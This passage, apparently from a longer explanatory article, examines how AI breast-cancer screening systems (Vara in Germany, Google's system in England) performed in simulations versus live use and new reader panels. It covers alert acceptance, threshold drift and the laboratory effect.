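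The replay of full automation also assumes that radiologists would judge the referred examinations as they did before. They might not, because their queue would be little more than a third as long and would lack most of the easy normal cases.

The data included only cancers that screening had found, so they left out *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a normal result and before the next screening round. Out of 1,000 cancers in such data, one radiologist would flag 872 and the combined system 898. But the programme had already found all 1,000, because at least one of its two readers had flagged each of them. Although the simulation could show the AI catching a cancer that one reader had missed, it could not show the programme finding a cancer that both had missed.

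### The live system in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports PRAIM, a study of the live system. From July 2021 to February 2023, 463,094 women attended screening at 12 sites, and 119 radiologists read their mammograms. Vara is among the authors' affiliations, and Leibig and Bunk worked on both studies.

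Radiologists remained responsible for every examination. Vara's viewing software tagged some examinations as "normal" in the worklist, but radiologists still had to read them. If a radiologist cleared an examination that the AI had classified as highly suspicious, the software displayed an alert marking the suspicious region and prompting a second look. The radiologist could accept or reject the alert, and the consensus conference made the final decision on recall. The AI never decided a case alone, so coverage, in the sense used for deferral systems, was zero.

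Each radiologist chose, for each examination, whether to use Vara's viewer or other software. An examination joined the AI group if at least one of its readers used Vara's viewer, so assignment was not random. The worklist showed the "normal" tags before radiologists chose their software. Some read the tagged examinations in Vara's viewer and switched to other software for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer at first lacked a useful zoom function. As a result, the AI had tagged 59.4% of examinations as normal in the AI group and 53.3% in the control group.

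Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this behaviour and had to change their analysis. They weighted the examinations so that the two groups matched on the AI's tag and on which radiologists had read them.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

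After adjustment, the programme found 17.6% more cancers with AI (plausible range 5.7% to 30.8%). It also recalled 2.5% fewer women, but that difference could be due to chance. The recall result depends heavily on the adjustment, because the unadjusted recall rate was 16% higher in the AI group. The AI group had more examinations tagged normal, so the tags can't explain its higher rate. The radiologists who used the AI most often probably recalled more women even without it. Because assignment was not random, an unrecorded reason for choosing one viewer could still bias both results.

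The alerts provide evidence on detection that doesn't depend on comparing the two groups. Radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts about examinations they had just cleared, and 204 of the women examined had cancer. That is about 0.8 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other reader might have caught some of them, and radiologists who expect an alert may look less carefully the first time.

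MASAI, a randomised trial that used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, also found about 20% more cancers, according to Eisemann and colleagues' summary. Recalls rose from 2.0% to 2.2%.

Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily mean that more women benefit. In PRAIM, 0.6 of the 1.0 additional cancers per 1,000 women were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become invasive. Finding it can prevent an invasive cancer or lead to unnecessary treatment.

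### Why 2.6 points and 17.6% are not comparable

Leibig and colleagues measured how many known cancers one reader would flag, while Eisemann and colleagues measured how many cancers the whole programme found after two readers and a consensus conference. When the AI helps one reader catch a cancer that the other would have caught anyway, it raises the first reader's sensitivity but not the programme's detection rate. Finding a cancer that both readers would have missed does raise the detection rate, but the 2022 dataset contained no such cancers. The 17.6% rise in detection is therefore not evidence for or against the 2.6-point gain in sensitivity.

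PRAIM directly tests the simulation's assumption that radiologists accept every AI warning. Live radiologists accepted only 48% of the 2,233 alerts they saw. The consensus conference then rejected about half of the accepted cases, so only 24% of alerts led to a recall. These rejections removed many false alarms, but they may also have removed some cancers. Eisemann and colleagues planned to follow up the women whose alerts radiologists had rejected.

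The "normal" tags may also have made radiologists less watchful. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, where neither reader submitted a report through the AI viewer, they found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. At the control group's rate, the AI group would have found about 36. But the numbers of cancers are small, the groups had different readers, and a radiologist who noticed something odd in a tagged examination might have switched to the other viewer.

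Eisemann and colleagues also used the live data for a new simulation in which nobody reads the tagged examinations. The estimated workload fell by 56.7%. Compared with the control group, detection was still 16.7% higher and recalls were 15.0% lower. These figures again depend on radiologists judging the remaining examinations as they had before. In the AI group, removing the tagged examinations would raise the share of women with a detectable cancer from 6.4 to 15.7 per 1,000. People usually report targets more readily when targets are more common, so radiologists might find more cancers than the simulation predicts and also recall more healthy women.

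### An AI as second reader in England

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, used stored mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services to test a Google system as a replacement for the second of two human readers. They followed the women for 39 months, so their data, unlike the German simulation's, included interval cancers and cancers found at the next screening round. They estimated that the AI would reduce reading time by 32% and raise cancer detection by 17.7% at services that arbitrate every recall.

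That gain counts cancers that would reach arbitration or further assessment, but a panel can still decide not to recall the woman. When the AI flags an examination that both human readers cleared, there is no panel decision to look up, because no panel discussed it.

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, collected the missing decisions. For 45,602 women from two London centres, they worked out which examinations would need arbitration with two human readers and which would need it with one human reader and the AI. Working in pairs, 22 readers then made 8,732 new arbitration decisions. They saw the mammograms, any images from the previous screening round, the human readers' notes and, where the AI was the second reader, the regions it had marked. The pairs also judged disagreements between two human readers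 again, even though stored decisions existed for these, so that both arrangements were tested under the same conditions.

Among the women were 723 who had cancer diagnosed within 39 months. The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| When the programme originally found the cancer | Women | Two people, before panel | Two people, after panel | Person and AI, before panel | Person and AI, after panel |
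|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At this screening | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Between rounds | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next round | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Total | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

Before arbitration, the AI arrangement flagged 70 more women with cancer, a gain of 17%. After arbitration, the difference fell to nine women, which could be due to chance. Nearly all of the simulated gain depended on the panel agreeing with the AI.

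The panels overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer, mostly women whose cancers were found later. Warren and colleagues knew the cancer's location for 84 of them. In 36 cases the AI had marked only the wrong places, so a recall might not have led to the diagnosis. In 24 others it had marked only the right place, and the panel still overruled it. The panels had good reason for caution, since they correctly overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged.

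The table also shows that new expert answers can differ from stored ones even without AI. The original process had recalled 352 women with cancer. When the new panels worked with two human readers' opinions, they recalled 347. They cleared 26 of the original 352 and recalled 21 women with cancer whom the original process had cleared. The stored decisions predicted the total well but were less reliable for individual women, as one would expect if individual answers vary while their distribution stays fixed.

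This was still not a live test. The human first readers' decisions came from the archive, and those readers had expected a human colleague to read the mammogram too. The pairs knew that their decisions would not affect any patient. Google staff co-wrote both English papers, while Warren and colleagues name a public funder, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research.

### When the old thresholds no longer fit

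Kelly and colleagues also ran the Google system on new mammograms at two London services between November 2023 and February 2024. Its results did not influence any woman's care. The researchers set the system's initial thresholds using historical data. After about two weeks it was flagging far more women than planned, and they reset the thresholds.

| Share of women flagged | Service 1 | Service 2 |
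|---|---|---|
| First reader, before reset | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| AI, before reset | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First reader, after reset | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| AI, after reset | 6.7% | 10% |

The target was for the AI to flag at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. Service 1 narrowly met it, but at service 2 the AI still flagged over five points more.

The AI could still tell cancer from healthy tissue as well as before, with an AUROC for individual breasts of 0.98 in both the old and the new data. But its scores had shifted, so at the old threshold it flagged a larger share of healthy women. Kelly and colleagues point to an eight-year gap between the tuning data and live use, during which the services introduced newer X-ray machines. In the retrospective data, the AI had already flagged 10.9% of women screened on a newer model of machine and 6.3% of those screened on an older one.

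A shift like this violates the first premise of the argument for replay, that the live system receives the same mix of cases and defers the same ones. In the retrospective study, the AI had flagged 6.5% of women. A service that used that rate to plan its panels' workload would have expected 650 flagged examinations per 10,000 women and received more than 1,100.

Vara's thresholds carried over better. The company had set them to tag about 60% of examinations as normal and trigger alerts on 1.5%, and in live use the shares were 56.7% and 1.5%. Vara monitored the system throughout and updated its AI models three times, so the shares may not stay this close to their targets in a system that nobody adjusts.

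### The laboratory effect

The pairs in Warren and colleagues' study were reading for research, and radiologists may read differently when a patient depends on the answer. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, asked nine experienced radiologists to read mammograms they had previously read in the clinic, mixed with a common set. On average, they had performed significantly better in the clinic, and they had differed less from one another there.

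In an Australian study, by contrast, readers did at least as well on test sets as in the clinic. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, gave ten expert readers test sets of 200 examinations that each reader had already reported in routine screening. When readers could see earlier images, their test and clinical readings agreed at 0.72 to 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement. Readers in a separate group, who read one set twice under identical conditions, agreed with themselves at 0.77, so most of the disagreement would probably have occurred without any change of setting.

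The apparent improvement in the Australian study may come from how Soh and colleagues chose the cases. They aimed for ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the same reader had missed, although five of the ten sets had fewer missed cancers. In a set with ten of each, the reader's clinical sensitivity was fixed at 50%, well below that of a typical screening radiologist. Even a reader who hadn't changed would probably find some of the missed cancers on a second reading, and these would probably outnumber any they newly missed. The study is therefore better evidence that test and clinical readings broadly agree than that people read better in tests.

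Soh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have favoured the clinic because readers there had computer aids or extra images that laboratory readers lacked. If so, a gap between laboratory and clinical performance can reflect missing information as well as lower stakes.

*Radiologist Self-training*, a later paper by Lewis, Borecky and colleagues (2022), compared 325 test readings at workshops with 237 at radiologists' workplaces and found no overall difference. Radiologists who worked for the national screening programme did better at workshops, where they found 84.5% of cancers compared with 78.2% at work. Those outside the programme correctly cleared more healthy women at work. Most of these comparisons were between different people, and 13 screening radiologists who read in both places showed no significant difference. In both places, radiologists read practice sets in which a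 third of the cases were cancer, so the study tests the effect of location but can't show what changes when they read for real patients.

The laboratory effect gives stored answers one advantage over newly collected ones. Leibig and colleagues replayed decisions from routine care, where the radiologists' mistakes could harm someone, while Warren and colleagues collected new decisions that put no patient at risk. Because the pairs judged both arrangements under the same conditions, a general drop in accuracy would affect both and largely cancel out, but a change in how far people trust an AI when nobody's health is at stake would not.

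### How the simulated results fared

| Simulated result | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Vara's AI can class about 60% of examinations as normal | 56.7% in live use | Held up |
| Google's AI separates cancers from healthy breasts | AUROC of 0.98 on new mammograms | Held up |
| Google's thresholds give an acceptable number of flags | Far too many flags in 2023 | Failed |
| An AI second reader raises detection by about 17% | About 2.5% after new panel decisions, possibly chance | Mostly disappeared |
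| Radiologists accept every AI warning | 48% accepted | Failed |
| Vara's AI and radiologists together find more cancers without more recalls | More cancers and similar recalls, after adjustment | Same direction, different measure |
| Radiologists are as accurate on referred cases when the AI decides the rest | None of these studies had such a queue | Not tested |
| Leaving cleared examinations unread saves more than half the reading work | Radiologists still read them all | Not tested |

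The results that held up in live use concern the AI alone, the part of a deferral system that stored mammograms can test most directly, though the thresholds still needed checking against current images. The results that failed or shrank mostly depended on people agreeing with the AI, and the archives contained no cases in which people had been asked whether they agreed.

The results that matter most for deferral remain untested. PRAIM recorded a median reading time of 16 seconds for examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds for those without a tag or alert, so radiologists already spent less time on the cases that the AI would clear. Removing those cases would cut the number of examinations to read by 56.7%, but reading time by a smaller share. Radiologists would also lose the chance to catch cancers the AI had missed, such as the 20 they found among these cases.
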